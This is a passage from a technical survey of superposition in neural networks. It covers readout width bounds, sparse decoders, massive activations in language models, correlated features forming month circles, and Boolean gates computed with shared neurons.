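If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any readout. Random directions have overlaps this small with high probability once the width reaches a constant times (k/ε)² log d, so this width is sufficient.

Proving the necessary width is difficult because the reading directions may differ from the writing directions. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of overlaps between the two, which has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most m. A known theorem states that if such a matrix has low rank, some off-diagonal entry must be large. Applying the theorem to every large subset of features shows that each subset contains an interfering pair. It then follows from a counting argument in graph theory that some readout has at least 2k overlaps above ε/k in magnitude. At least k of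 these have the same sign, so activating those k features together shifts the readout by more than ε.

The example with ten active features shows how demanding this standard is. With 100,000 features and ε = 0.5, their construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to succeed with 99% probability, but the layer in the example has only 1,000. The ten feature directions best aligned with a typical inactive feature overlap with it by about 0.125 on average. If an input activates exactly those ten features, the inactive feature reads 1.25, which is higher than the correct reading for an active feature.

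Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound when features are 0 or 1 and the decoder only has to separate the two values with a cutoff, provided k is below √d. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU does not improve the scaling. Binary values do help against typical interference, but not against the worst combination of active features.

Vompa drops the requirement that one code work for every combination. He fixes a set of at most k active features, draws the directions at random, and assumes that no value exceeds 1 in size. Without noise, all d readouts are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

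m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

For the same example and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,350 dimensions instead of 22,000. The width now grows in proportion to k, because k overlaps with random signs add up to about √k times a single overlap, rather than k times as in the worst case. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, a Gaussian estimate like the one in the example closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare.

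If each coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ, the largest σ that the guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log d), so the number of features can grow a great deal before the tolerable noise changes much. The guarantee depends more heavily on the assumption that the directions are independent of which features occur together. This assumption can fail because training can align the directions of related features, and because someone searching for a harmful input does not sample at random.

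### Decoders that estimate all features together

Unlike noise, interference is fully determined by the other active features, so a decoder that estimates all the features together can subtract it. Basis pursuit, a standard decoder from the field of signal processing called compressed sensing, returns the feature vector f with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Wf = h. For suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every vector with at most k nonzero values, using a width proportional to k log(d/k). The values can be continuous and arbitrarily large. In the example, k ln(d/k) is about 92, so 1,000 dimensions are enough even if the constant of proportionality is as large as 10.

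The method also tolerates some noise. Vompa cites classical results showing that the error stays within a constant multiple of the noise, provided every small set of feature directions is nearly perpendicular. For continuous features, a better decoder can eliminate interference but not noise. Even if the decoder were given the ten active features and only had to estimate their strengths, noise of 0.1 per coordinate would leave an error of about 0.1 in each value. If the values were binary, rounding would remove that error.

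The guarantees make different assumptions about the size of feature values:

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Assumed values | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | every set of k active features | −1 to 1 | between (k²/log k) log(d/k) and k² log d |
| Linear readout and cutoff (Garg and colleagues) | every set of k active features | 0 or 1 | at least (k²/log k) log(d/k) |
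| Fixed linear readout (Vompa) | one set of k active features, random directions, with high probability | −1 to 1 | k log d is enough |
| Basis pursuit | every set of k active features | any size | k log(d/k) is enough |

The Welch bound is not in the table because it concerns only the directions and assumes nothing about the values.

Basis pursuit solves an optimization problem for every input, which a single layer of a network cannot do. Several layers could approximate it by repeatedly estimating the features and correcting the estimates. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle run such procedures. If language models do so, they could store features more densely than a linear probe or a standard sparse autoencoder can read, though he calls the connection to real language models speculative.

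### One large feature

If one of the ten active features has a value of 20, the interference variance, which is the sum of the squared active values divided by the width, is (9 + 400)/1000 = 0.409. The typical interference rises from 0.1 to 0.64, and the large feature alone would produce 0.63. About a fifth of the inactive features now exceed the cutoff of 0.5, producing more than 20,000 false positives in a layer with 100,000 features. The cutoff also misses about a fifth of the nine small active features.

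The linear guarantees for values between −1 and 1 still apply if one divides every value by 20, but the permitted error must then shrink by the same factor, which multiplies the sufficient width by 400. If only one feature is large at a time, the variance formula gives a milder requirement of about 41,000 dimensions to bring the interference back to 0.1. Heavy-tailed values therefore make shared values harder to read, even though they make sharing dimensions more attractive in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues.

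Normalizing the activations does not solve this problem. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a fixed length before each layer. This scales signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, as Vompa points out. In the example, the large feature makes the vector about 6.4 times as long. Rescaling it to its usual length brings the interference back down to 0.1, and the false positives disappear. But the nine small features now have readings of about 0.16, so nearly all of them fall below the cutoff.

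A larger negative bias or a higher cutoff has a similar drawback. Without normalization, the cutoff would have to rise to 3.2 to restore the original false-positive rate, and features of size 1 would then almost never register. If the cutoff were fixed at 3.2, it would also miss these features on ordinary inputs, where a cutoff of 0.5 worked well.

A better remedy is to remove the large feature before reading the others. Its own readout is 20, with an error of about 0.1. Subtracting its estimated contribution leaves a typical error of only about 0.003 in the other readouts, so the 0.5 cutoff works again. This takes an extra computation step. Matching pursuit applies the same idea repeatedly, finding the strongest feature and subtracting it each time.

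Vompa compared this approach with others on activations from one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model. He replaced the activations with reconstructions from different sparse autoencoders and measured how much the model's loss rose above its normal value of 1.98. The loss rose by 0.100 with a standard one-step encoder and by 0.041 with matching pursuit. A method that repeatedly adjusts all the estimates together raised it by 0.098 to 0.132, no better than the one-step encoder. In the image model CLIP, both matching pursuit and the joint method improved on the one-step encoder. Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of feature strengths, which falls off steeply and includes extreme outliers in Qwen3-4B but is flatter in CLIP.

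The network could also give the large feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. This would remove its interference but use up one of the 1,000 dimensions. It works well if the large values always come from the same few features, but not if any feature can occasionally become large.

### Massive activations in language models

Language models contain a few extremely large values, known as massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in three models. They always occur in particular coordinates of the residual stream, such as 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2. In a layer of width 1,000, a readout that spreads its weight evenly has a weight of about 0.032 on each coordinate, so a value of 3,000 in one coordinate would add about 95 to the reading. This would make ordinary features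 nearly unreadable unless their readouts avoid that coordinate, though it wouldn't matter if the network doesn't need those features at that position in the text.

Good evidence supports the second possibility. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in Llama and Qwen models occur mostly at the first position of the text and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the word-pieces in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. At these positions, as the toy calculation predicts, normalization suppresses almost everything outside the few large coordinates, so the next layer receives nearly the same vector whichever word-piece is there.

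The large values arise in one or two early blocks of the network. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward block acts on a few coordinates approximately as

output = λ(s·h)²,

where s is a particular direction of length 1, h is the normalized activation vector and λ is very large. Vectors that point along s produce huge outputs, and most other vectors produce almost none. The residual stream carries the result through the middle of the network until a late block adds roughly the opposite value and cancels it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the values to a single feed-forward block, which produces them when one input coordinate is sufficiently large or, in some models, sufficiently small.

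These values cannot simply be deleted. In the three-model comparison, holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network raised the loss in every model, though the test used only eight text sequences and the intervention was a strong one. Sun and colleagues argue that the nearly constant vectors act like extra parameters of the model. Many attention heads, the components that move information between positions, attend to these vectors by default.

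A crowded residual stream does not fully explain massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with a separate, protected channel for its answer. Massive activations reappeared in whichever representation the model used to produce its output. But changing the normalization can largely prevent them. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design, 520 with a normalization step added after each block, and 92 in a variant that also changed the normalization inside the attention layers. Neither change harmed the models' predictions.

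Massive activations are a poor match for the example in which one large feature disturbs the readouts of all the others, because they are nearly constant and occur in only a few coordinates at a few positions. Moderate differences in strength among ordinary features may matter more for interference in the rest of the text.

### How strongly ordinary features vary

Researchers usually measure feature strengths with sparse autoencoders, which learn directions, called latents, that estimate the features. These strengths can vary widely, as the outliers in Vompa's measurements on Qwen3-4B show. Since interference variance depends on squared strengths, a latent with three times the usual strength contributes as much variance as nine latents of the usual strength.

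A wide range of activation strengths does not prove that the underlying features are continuous, because each binary feature could have its own "on" level, and some weak activations could be interference that activated a latent.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent in a small language model that responds to documentation inside program code when strongly active, but to many unrelated contexts when weakly active. This pattern could come from a binary feature with interference, a continuous feature, or a latent that mixes several features.

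Quirke and colleagues tested more directly whether activation strengths carry useful information by forcing every active latent to have the value 1. They mainly used transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that predicts a layer's output from its input, and trained them on two models of the SmolLM2 family. The model's loss rose more when binary versions replaced the original layer than when continuous versions did, which suggests that the strengths do carry useful information. In one layer, the binary version also developed latents that were active on more than half of all word-pieces and had no clear meaning, while no latent in the continuous version was active on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that these latents encode information that the weaker activations had carried.

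The very frequent latents that Quirke and colleagues found may come partly from their training method rather than from binary values themselves. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder had some consistently high channels, which its binary autoencoder lacked. The paper attributes their absence to the way it normalizes activations and measures their strength.

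The loss from making latents binary also depends on what one wants to read. Quirke and colleagues tested how well a few latents could predict whether a text contained a given concept. After both versions were trained further to preserve the language model's output, the binary latents predicted better than the continuous ones in three of four layers. Knowing which latents were active was often enough to tell whether a concept was present, although their strengths helped to reproduce the layer's output.

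## Correlated features and helpful interference

In the models described so far, interference is an error. If features are independent, the activity of other features gives no information about the value of feature i, so each overlap only adds unwanted variance to the readout of i. The best arrangement therefore keeps overlaps small or negative. It doesn't matter which features overlap, so neighbouring features can be unrelated.

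### Neighbours with related meanings

In language models, neighbouring directions often have something in common. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) measures the cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1) between sparse-autoencoder latents that respond to informal language in several languages. The average was much higher among these latents than among randomly chosen ones, where it was about 0.001.

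Some groups of features are also ordered. The directions for months and weekdays lie on circles that follow the calendar, and Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the standard account cannot explain this. If someone listed every feature and the inputs on which it is active, then placed the directions at random, the order would be lost. One of the researchers who had found the circles replied that such shapes were rare, since only the weekdays and months looked clearly interesting among roughly 2,000 clusters of latents from Mistral 7B. Another reader thought Mendel conceded too much by letting the standard account specify the correlations between features, because a complete list of correlations nearly determines the directions.

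Correlations between features already affected their geometry in the 2022 autoencoder. It placed features that switch on together at right angles when it had enough dimensions, and otherwise placed them side by side or merged them into a single direction. But Elhage and colleagues used small sets of features with no correlation between sets, whereas the words in a real text are correlated in many overlapping ways.

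### When interference has the right sign

Suppose two features have equal variance and correlation ρ, and share one dimension as h = f₁ + f₂. The best linear readout of either feature then has

R² = (1 + ρ)/2.

For independent features this is 1/2, the same limit as for the antipodal pair. For ρ = 0.9 it is 0.95, because the second feature is usually a good substitute for the first. The formula is the same for binary and continuous features.

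Prieto and colleagues work out the general case by splitting the tied autoencoder's output into signal and interference:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ), where Iᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ.

Without the ReLU, the model is a linear autoencoder, and measuring every feature from its mean removes the bias. The best such autoencoder projects the feature vector onto the data's top m principal components, the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The matrix P = WᵀW performs this projection.

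Now suppose the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, meaning that the d features vary in at most m independent ways. Every feature vector then already lies in the space onto which P projects, so Pf = f. Row i of this equation is ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ = fᵢ, and therefore

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

The interference is exactly proportional to the signal and supplies the part of the value that the feature's own direction leaves out.

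For example, the twelve features fⱼ = cos(θ − 2πj/12) all depend on one uniformly distributed angle θ, and their covariance has rank two. The best two-dimensional code arranges their directions like the hours on a clock face, each with squared length 1/6. Each feature then contributes one sixth of its own reconstructed value, and the other eleven contribute the remaining five sixths. Reducing the overlaps at all would make the reconstruction worse.

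This code can be exact only because the twelve features are determined by two numbers. In real data the covariance is at best approximately low-rank, so the projection leaves an error εᵢ = fᵢ − f̂ᵢ. The interference becomes (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − εᵢ, and the expected squared errors add up to the variance in the discarded components. A ReLU with a negative bias is still useful because it can suppress the error on absent features.

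### The bag-of-words experiment

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues needed data whose features they knew. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words occur in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million samples and held back another 180,000 for validation.

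In this data, "January" occurs with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, as the months do in a principal component analysis of the raw data. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" are both present, "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions to that readout nearly cancel.

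A linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. This alone is weaker evidence for helpful interference than it may seem, because the definition only requires each direction to overlap with another, however slightly, and the months are frequent words that a model could represent in nearly separate dimensions.

The word "Beatles" is a better test. The model barely reconstructs it when it is the only active word, but on real passages "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members all have an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the model reconstructs the word better in context than alone. The model reconstructs "Christmas" alone as 0.2 instead of 1, and context again helps in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helps in every sample because of words like "barometric".

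The readout for "Beatles" therefore partly measures whether the passage is about the Beatles. The negative bias and the ReLU suppress false positives when the topic fits but the word is missing. The bias also makes the output too low when the word appears in an unusual context. Activating one feature at a time works well in the 2022 model, but a researcher who did so here would wrongly conclude that the model had hardly stored "Beatles".

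Most of the words the model recovers well still depend on the ReLU. Using a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that an 800-dimensional model held the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. The other 5,405 words presumably missed the threshold with both decoders. Since 800 dimensions have room for 522 words at right angles, the first count doesn't show that correlations let a linear decoder read more words than there are dimensions. The comparisons between a word alone and the same word in context are stronger evidence for helpful interference.

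### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Weight decay is a common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights. If a model uses the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature's signal has to come from its own direction, which therefore needs a squared length of about 1. The squared lengths for d features then add up to about d. In the linear solution, they add up to the sum of the eigenvalues of P, which is m because a projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 instead of about 10,000. This reduction is only worthwhile if the covariance is close enough to low rank for the projection to reconstruct the data well.

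Prieto and colleagues used tied weights throughout and left untied autoencoders to future work. The comparison of total squared norms should still hold for untied weights. With separate reading and writing directions vᵢ and wᵢ, a full-strength signal requires vᵢ·wᵢ = 1 and hence ‖vᵢ‖² + ‖wᵢ‖² ≥ 2, so both totals double. This doesn't show whether training would produce the same arrangements.

The trained models followed the predicted pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the models became wider, the directions for the months approached right angles to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

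Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. A model can place a rare medical term near other medical terms because they occur together, while storing almost nothing that distinguishes it from them. A direction's closeness to those of related features is therefore poor evidence that the model represents that feature accurately.

In longer text blocks, more words are active, fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder can reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. Blocks of 20 records therefore favour helpful interference. A language model has no obvious need to keep a list of all the words in text that long, so the balance between the two mechanisms could be quite different in language models.

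### From a circle to antipodal pairs

A smaller experiment shows the two mechanisms replacing each other. Prieto and colleagues generated twelve artificial binary features that behave like months. For each sample they picked a month, blurred it slightly into an angle θ, and switched on feature j with probability

1/(1 + e^{−u}), where u = β cos(θ − 2πj/12) + b.

With the values listed for data of this kind, β = 5 and b = −2, a feature is active about 95% of the time in its own month, 12% of the time three months away and 0.1% of the time six months away. On average, 4.3 of the twelve features are active, so the data are not very sparse.

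With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear autoencoder did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, while the linear model continued to follow the principal components. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

The switch at six dimensions makes sense because that is the smallest width with room for six antipodal pairs. Opposite months make good pairs because they are active together in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with about 13% if the features were independent. Correlation helps both codes, since the circle relies on neighbouring months occurring together and the pairs rely on opposite months almost never doing so. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that the geometry depends not only on correlation but also on the rest of the feature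 distribution and the training objective.

All the features in these experiments are binary, as in the Boolean constructions, and the activation vectors contain no added noise, yet the circles, clusters and helpful interference still appear. The standard account fails here because it assumes that features are independent, and it would still fail if it allowed them to be continuous but kept that assumption.

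### Circles from word counts

Prieto and colleagues reproduced their main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and with a small transformer. At each position, the transformer had to predict which words had already appeared in the text. Much like the autoencoder's task, this favors recording which words are present, so the resulting clusters and circles provide little evidence about models that predict the next word.

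Stronger evidence comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They begin with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a single vector based only on which words occur near each other. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with the entries

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

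where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies.

Suppose each entry in a 12 × 12 table of co-occurrence between months depends only on the number of months separating the pair. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, as it does in Wikipedia, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. This wave completes one cycle per year, so its sine and cosine coordinates put the months on a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings and inside large language models.

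*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) later recovered the circle from a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average co-occurrence at each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among individual pairs of months. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the learned ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. The paper's theory also covers other symmetries. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, it predicts two interleaved circles, and the match with the learned positions was 0.98.

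The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while number words were not. The low-rank structure therefore comes from a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. The corresponding eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of the matrix.

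Karkada and colleagues made this deletion in the statistics for word embeddings, not in a language model's training text. For language models, the evidence is still that the predicted shapes resemble the observed ones. Language models also use context in ways that fixed word counts cannot capture. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Co-occurrence also does not explain every circle, since networks trained on modular addition form circles even though their inputs are uncorrelated.

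## Boolean gates computed with shared neurons

Storing features and reading them back leaves their values unchanged. A network also has to combine them, for example to detect that a text is in French and is about football. For binary features, one neuron is enough:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A layer with one such neuron for every pair of d features would need d(d − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. If only a few features are active at once, the pairs can share neurons, and the layer can compute many more gates than it has neurons. This is called computation in superposition.

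### The universal-AND construction

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, design a layer from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features. They call this task universal AND. In the simplest version, each feature has its own input coordinate and at most k features are active. The layer works in three steps:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features. A feature enters with weight 1 with a small probability q, and with weight 0 otherwise.
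2. Every neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none.
3. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all neurons that read both features.

With 10,000 neurons, q = 0.05 and 1,000 features, three of which are active, an average pair of features shares 25 neurons. If both features in the pair are active, each shared neuron outputs 1, or 2 if it also reads the third active feature, and the average is about 1.05. If only one is active, a shared neuron outputs 0 unless it also reads another active feature, and the average is about 0.1. If neither is active, the average is about 0.007. Applying a cutoff of 1/2 to the average therefore usually gives the right answer, and the layer computes about 50 times as many gates as it has neurons. By chance, the pair with the least overlap shares only five or six neurons.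 To keep the gates for such pairs reliable, Hänni and colleagues let q shrink more slowly than 1/√m, so that the number of shared neurons grows with d.

The first step relies on sparsity, not on binary values, but the second relies on binary values in two ways. The bias of −1 silences a single active feature only if its value is at most 1, and two active features produce an output of 1 only if their values add up to 2. In the third step, averaging reduces the interference from other features, because those features differ from neuron to neuron, but it can't reduce an error that all the shared neurons have in common. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is the wrong function for the inputs, averaging 25 copies of it leaves the same error.

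According to the paper, a width proportional to (log d)⁸/ε² is enough to keep every error below ε when the input has one coordinate per feature. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, so this bound is of little use for layers of realistic size. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the abstract gives a width of d^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the theorem in the main text gives √d/ε². Their survey uses √d here and reserves the exponent 2/3 for circuits with many layers, where it also appears in the paper's theorems.

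A rough estimate supports an exponent of 2/3 if the feature directions are random. Each neuron then reads about d/√m features, each with interference of about √(k/m). If the interference terms are independent, they add up to about √(dk)/m^(3/4), which is below 1 only when m exceeds (dk)^(2/3). The proof sketch for √d does not explain how the construction avoids this limit.

### The gate on graded inputs

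With continuous inputs, the single gate can miss an AND or produce a false one. Two features at half strength give ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, the same output as two absent features. One feature of strength 3 gives ReLU(3 + 0 − 1) = 2, a false AND. In the shared layer, every neuron that takes this strong feature as input outputs at least 2. In the example with 1,000 features, one strong feature would produce false ANDs with all 999 others.

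Whether two half-strength features should produce an output of 0 depends on what "and" means for graded values. Two natural choices are the product x₁x₂ and the minimum of x₁ and x₂, which both match the Boolean AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs are the probabilities of two independent events, the product is the probability that both occur. If the events may be dependent, that probability can be anywhere from ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the minimum, so for inputs between 0 and 1 the ReLU gate gives the lowest possible value. When one input exceeds 1, the gate no longer computes an AND, because its output can be positive even if the other input is 0.

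| Inputs | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Product | Minimum | Each input rounded, then the ReLU gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The last column uses a function from Hänni and colleagues,

round(x) = 3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

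which sends everything below 1/3 to 0 and everything above 2/3 to 1, with a straight line in between. Rounding first removes the false AND. It also discards the strengths, so it repairs the construction only if later layers don't need them.

Rounding also takes two ReLUs per feature, or 2,000 for 1,000 features, which is small next to half a million gates. But features in superposition outnumber the neurons, so the layer cannot give each one its own pair. Hänni and colleagues solve this problem in their correction layers for deep circuits by having each neuron mix several features and rounding the total. This works because every active feature contributes exactly 1 or −1 to such a neuron, so the correct total is a whole number. Graded features have no such whole-number totals, so the shared version of the repair works only if the features are already discrete, which is what the rounding was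 supposed to ensure.

Any continuous rounding function also leaves some inputs between off and on. Hänni and colleagues state a stronger limit. They consider two inputs between −1 and 1 that count as "on" when they are above zero, and state that no ReLU layer can make the AND of the two separable by a linear readout and a cutoff. This is not correct as stated, because the minimum is a counterexample. It is positive exactly when both inputs are, and three neurons can compute it:

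min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Their argument does prove the weaker claim that a ReLU layer with finite weights cannot return nearly 1 whenever both inputs are above zero and nearly 0 otherwise, because its output changes gradually with its inputs.

### Random weights and a different readout

Hänni and colleagues prove that random weights also work. If all weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and all biases are zero, a linear readout can, with high probability, recover every pairwise AND. The required width is again proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

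This layer treats graded inputs quite differently from the sparse construction. To see how, let every weight be 1 or −1 and suppose that only x₁ and x₂ are active. Among the neurons whose two weights agree, half output x₁ + x₂ and half output 0, so they average (x₁ + x₂)/2. The neurons whose weights disagree average |x₁ − x₂|/2. The difference is

(x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2 = min(x₁, x₂).

The readout is therefore a graded AND. Two features at half strength give 0.5. A feature of strength 3 on its own gives 0, because the two groups of neurons respond to it equally and the subtraction cancels their responses.

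The weakness of this readout is that other active features change its scale. With a third feature of strength z, it becomes

½[max(x₁ + x₂, z) − max(|x₁ − x₂|, z)].

When only two features are active, the reading is the smaller of their strengths, x₁ and x₂. If both have strength 1, the reading is 1, but it falls to 0.5 when a third feature has strength 1 and to 0 once the third feature's strength reaches 2. A strong third feature therefore causes false negatives rather than false positives. If many other features are active and their combined contribution to a neuron is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation R much larger than x₁ and x₂, the same weights and readout give about 0.8x₁x₂/R, which is a scaled-down product instead of a minimum.

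The proof for inputs in superposition assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. Hänni and colleagues describe two extra layers that can lengthen the shorter vectors. Allowing for strong features would require a large common length on every input, which would weaken every AND reading relative to the remaining noise.

Neurons that square their input avoid the problem of scale. Suppose each neuron computes (Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² with random weights of 1 or −1. Multiplying each output by that neuron's w₁w₂ and averaging over neurons gives 2x₁x₂, apart from random error, whatever the values of the other features. Hänni and colleagues took the idea for their ReLU proof from this case. Real networks can approximate squaring, as the block that creates massive activations in Llama 2 7B does.

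### Limits on storing and computing

The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for certain families of tasks, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m output features.

One family consists of all ordered lists of pairwise ANDs. In one task, the first output might be x₃ AND x₁₇, the second x₅ AND x₄₀, and so on. Because the architecture is fixed and only its parameters determine which task it performs, each task needs a different parameter setting, so there must be at least as many settings as tasks. The number of tasks grows so fast with the number of outputs, d′, that the parameters must contain at least on the order of d′ log d′ bits.

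Suppose 10,000 features enter a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and 8 bits per weight, or 8 million bits in total. There are about 50 million pairs of features, so specifying one pair takes about 25.6 bits. The layer can therefore compute at most about 310,000 freely chosen ANDs, no matter how its neurons are shared.

Adler and Shavit also show that the limit keeps the same form when a network may be wrong on any fixed fraction of the test inputs below one half. To prove this, they select a set of tasks that differ from each other on so many inputs that a network cannot be mostly right on two of them at once.

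Converting the bound from bits to neurons also requires assuming square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers, and a fixed number of bits per parameter. Finite precision is essential because a single weight with unlimited digits could encode any list of gates. The bound is weaker if the network can output the required ANDs in any order.

The limit also concerns families of tasks, so it does not apply to universal AND, which is a single fixed task. The 10,000 neurons in the earlier example make half a million ANDs readable, but reading particular ones requires readout weights, which are not counted in the layer's width.

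The lower bound also holds for continuous features. A network that computes the minimum or the product of graded inputs also computes AND when the inputs are 0 or 1, so it needs at least as many bits. The matching construction, which uses on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons and makes no errors, does not extend in the same way because it depends on binary values. For features that take part in few gates, it assigns each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of the gate's inputs to it. A bias of −1 detects when both are active, and later steps reset small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. The basic version allows two active features, and the width grows exponentially if more are active. Adler and Shavit note that the analysis does not capture the continuous nature of modern models.

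### Expected errors and complete reliability

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how wide a stored vector must be for threshold gates to read it directly. Each of the d binary features has a random Gaussian direction, and k features are active. The gate for a pair adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cutoff. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the natural cutoff is 3/2. Each gate has its own readout unit, but the width counts only the stored vector.

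The required width depends on whether the expected number of wrong gates must approach zero or all gates must be correct with probability approaching one. If log k is much smaller than log d, a cutoff of 3/2 requires a width of about 16k log d for the first criterion and 8k log d for the second. Raising the cutoff reduces the required width because pairs with an inactive feature are far more common than pairs with two active ones. The best cutoff reduces the widths to 4k log d and 2k log d. If log k is nearly as large as log d, all four widths are about the same.

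The gap arises because gates share readings. Consider the roughly kd pairs with exactly one active feature. Each single reading has interference of about √(k/m), so the sum of two has a variance of 2k/m. An expected count adds up the error probabilities of all kd gates as if each were a separate chance to fail. The largest of kd independent sums would be about √(2k/m)·√(2 log(kd)), and keeping it below 1/2 requires

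m > 16k log(kd).

But there are only k active readings and about d inactive ones. The largest sum that can actually occur combines the largest of each, so all gates are correct if

m > 4k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log d))².

When k is small compared with d, this is close to 8k log d. At widths between the two, nearly every draw of the features produces no errors, but in a very rare draw, one unusually large reading makes a huge number of gates fail together.

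Li and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with k = 1,024. In the most extreme case, d = k⁶⁴, a number with 193 digits, all 4,096 simulated draws were correct even though the expected number of wrong gates was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. At the smaller size of d = k⁴, or about a trillion features, the expected number dropped below one at about 1.23 times the width that marks the transition to reliability. A researcher who measures average errors could therefore badly underestimate how often a layer works perfectly, though the difference is modest at sizes closer to those of real networks. Both criteria assume that the active features are random. The layer needs a width proportional to k² log d to be correct for every possible combination of active features.

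These widths depend on the gap between sums of 1 and 2. Suppose active features can have any strength between a and 1. The sum can then be as high as 1 with one active feature and as low as 2a with two, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 2a − 1. With a cutoff in the middle of the gap, this multiplies the required width by up to 1/(2a − 1)², which is a factor of four when a = 0.75. If a is 0.5 or less, no cutoff on the sum can separate one active feature from two, even without interference.

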